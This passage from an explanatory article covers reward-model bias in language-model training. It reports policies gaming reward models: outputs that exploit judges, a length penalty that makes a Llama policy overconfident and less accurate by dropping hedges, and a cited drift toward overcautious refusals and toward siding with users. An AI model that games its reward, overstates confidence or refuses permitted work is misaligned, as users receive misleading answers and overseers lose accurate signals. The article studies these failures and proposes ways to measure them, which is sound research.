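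The judges without a rubric are also language models, so their verdicts may differ from those of human experts. A developer could add criteria that penalise false or irrelevant claims, but the judge would then have to detect those claims, which is harder than checking whether a response mentions a topic.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores. A developer could therefore use the minimum to decide when to stop training. The training judge's reward could not be used this way because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

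### Letting people edit what a model infers

A rubric sets out in advance what a judge should reward. Another option is to show people what a model has inferred from their choices and let them correct it. If someone chose a correct answer that happened to contain a list, and the model inferred that they like lists, they could delete that inference.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) try to make small models of one person's preferences rely less on shallow cues. A language model reads pairs of options, such as films, and writes reasons for choosing each. It condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as humour or emotional depth, and scores the options on each. A regression then finds the direction in a text embedding that best matches the scores on each dimension. The preference model learns one weight per named dimension instead of one for each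 of the embedding's 4,096 numbers.

The team tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about themselves, such as that they love emotional depth. One group of these participants could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy at predicting a person's other choices.

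| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences, compared with named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing their strength, compared with named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random directions are a weak baseline. Principal component analysis, which produces unnamed directions, predicted choices about as well as the named dimensions for films and slightly worse for dilemmas. The names are useful mainly because people can edit them.

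People's approval of the edited model does not reliably show whether the edits improved it. For films, participants clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their decisions to keep or remove inferences, even though those decisions had not improved the predictions.

The method is also less developed for chatbot responses. Its 15 dimensions, which include conciseness and structure, captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15–17% in the other domains. The team did not test these dimensions with people, so it is unclear whether editing would help a reward model trained on a crowd's votes.

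### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

The main objection to these repairs is that removing one cue does not remove the incentive to score highly, so the policy may exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama. They subtracted a penalty for length from the score:

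reward = score − λ × tokens / 100.

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ. The table shows the averages.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence on the trivia questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
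| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. But at λ = 8, the policy got many more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident, which widened the gap between its confidence and accuracy from 24 to 43 points. Confidence and accuracy stayed about the same in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the wider gap. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

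The multiple-choice result is only limited reassurance because those questions require just a single letter. The penalty was also severe at λ = 8, where an extra 100 tokens lowered a response's score by 8 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with an 8-point lead has a 99.97% chance of being chosen. At λ = 4, the damage was smaller and not statistically clear.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy became overconfident because hedging takes extra words. The reward model already scores hedged answers lower, so a policy that drops "I'm not entirely sure, but" gets a higher score and avoids part of the penalty. They did not test this directly, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that the policy shifted from one cue to another. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

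### How correlated cues produce substitution

A simplified version of the team's mathematics shows how this can happen even when a repair removes exactly the cue it targets. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations, and that training follows the formula from the previous section with β = 1. Training then multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^score.

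If the three features follow bell curves in the policy's original responses, rewarding length also increases whatever tends to accompany length, and decreases whatever tends to be absent from long responses. Removing length from the score undoes both effects:

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence)

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality).

The table applies these formulas to four policies.

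| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The repair works |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence rises too |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Confidence replaces length, and quality falls |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | The repair removes useful information |

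The four rows have the same reward model and repair, and differ only in the policy's writing habits. A benchmark that scores a fixed set of responses would therefore give the same result for all four. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds for any such benchmark, even one that records the true quality of every response.

Substitution thus requires the targeted cue to be correlated with another cue in the policy's own responses. For quality to fall as well, the targeted cue must carry some information about quality. The policy must also have responded to the targeted cue, or removing it would change little.

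Such correlations occur in practice. The team examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor siding with the writer. The team also cites a study by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a length penalty drifted towards overcautious refusals, though that study showed this only through examples.

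### What a fair test has to measure

A test of a repaired reward model has to include the responses it selects. For example, Huang and colleagues (2025) correct for length by fitting a curve to the relationship between length and score across many prompts, then subtracting the curve from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to five reward models, the average correlation between length and score across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the models, the same-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative, so the correction made them favor shorter responses.

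Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. They recommend several measurements:

- **Quality after optimisation.** Use the reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, before and after the repair, and have an independent judge assess the results.
- **Cues that the repair did not target.** Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the selected responses.
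- **More than one policy.** Test policies from at least two model families, since their habits may differ as they do in the table above.
- **The spread of the scores.** Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but has the same effect in training as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.
- **The strength of the repair.** If a full correction lowers quality, try a weaker one. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing useful information.

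A fix may also seem to reduce exploitation only because it slows training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses this by tracking both the reward on the complete rubric and the ratings of a stronger judge from another model family.

Some of these measurements are difficult where reward models are most useful, such as in advice and conversation. Developers use reward models there because they can't count correct answers as they can for trivia. An independent judge would be a person or another language model, and either would have biases. The test also covers only the cues that a developer thinks to measure, and few developers would think to check for triple spaces between words.
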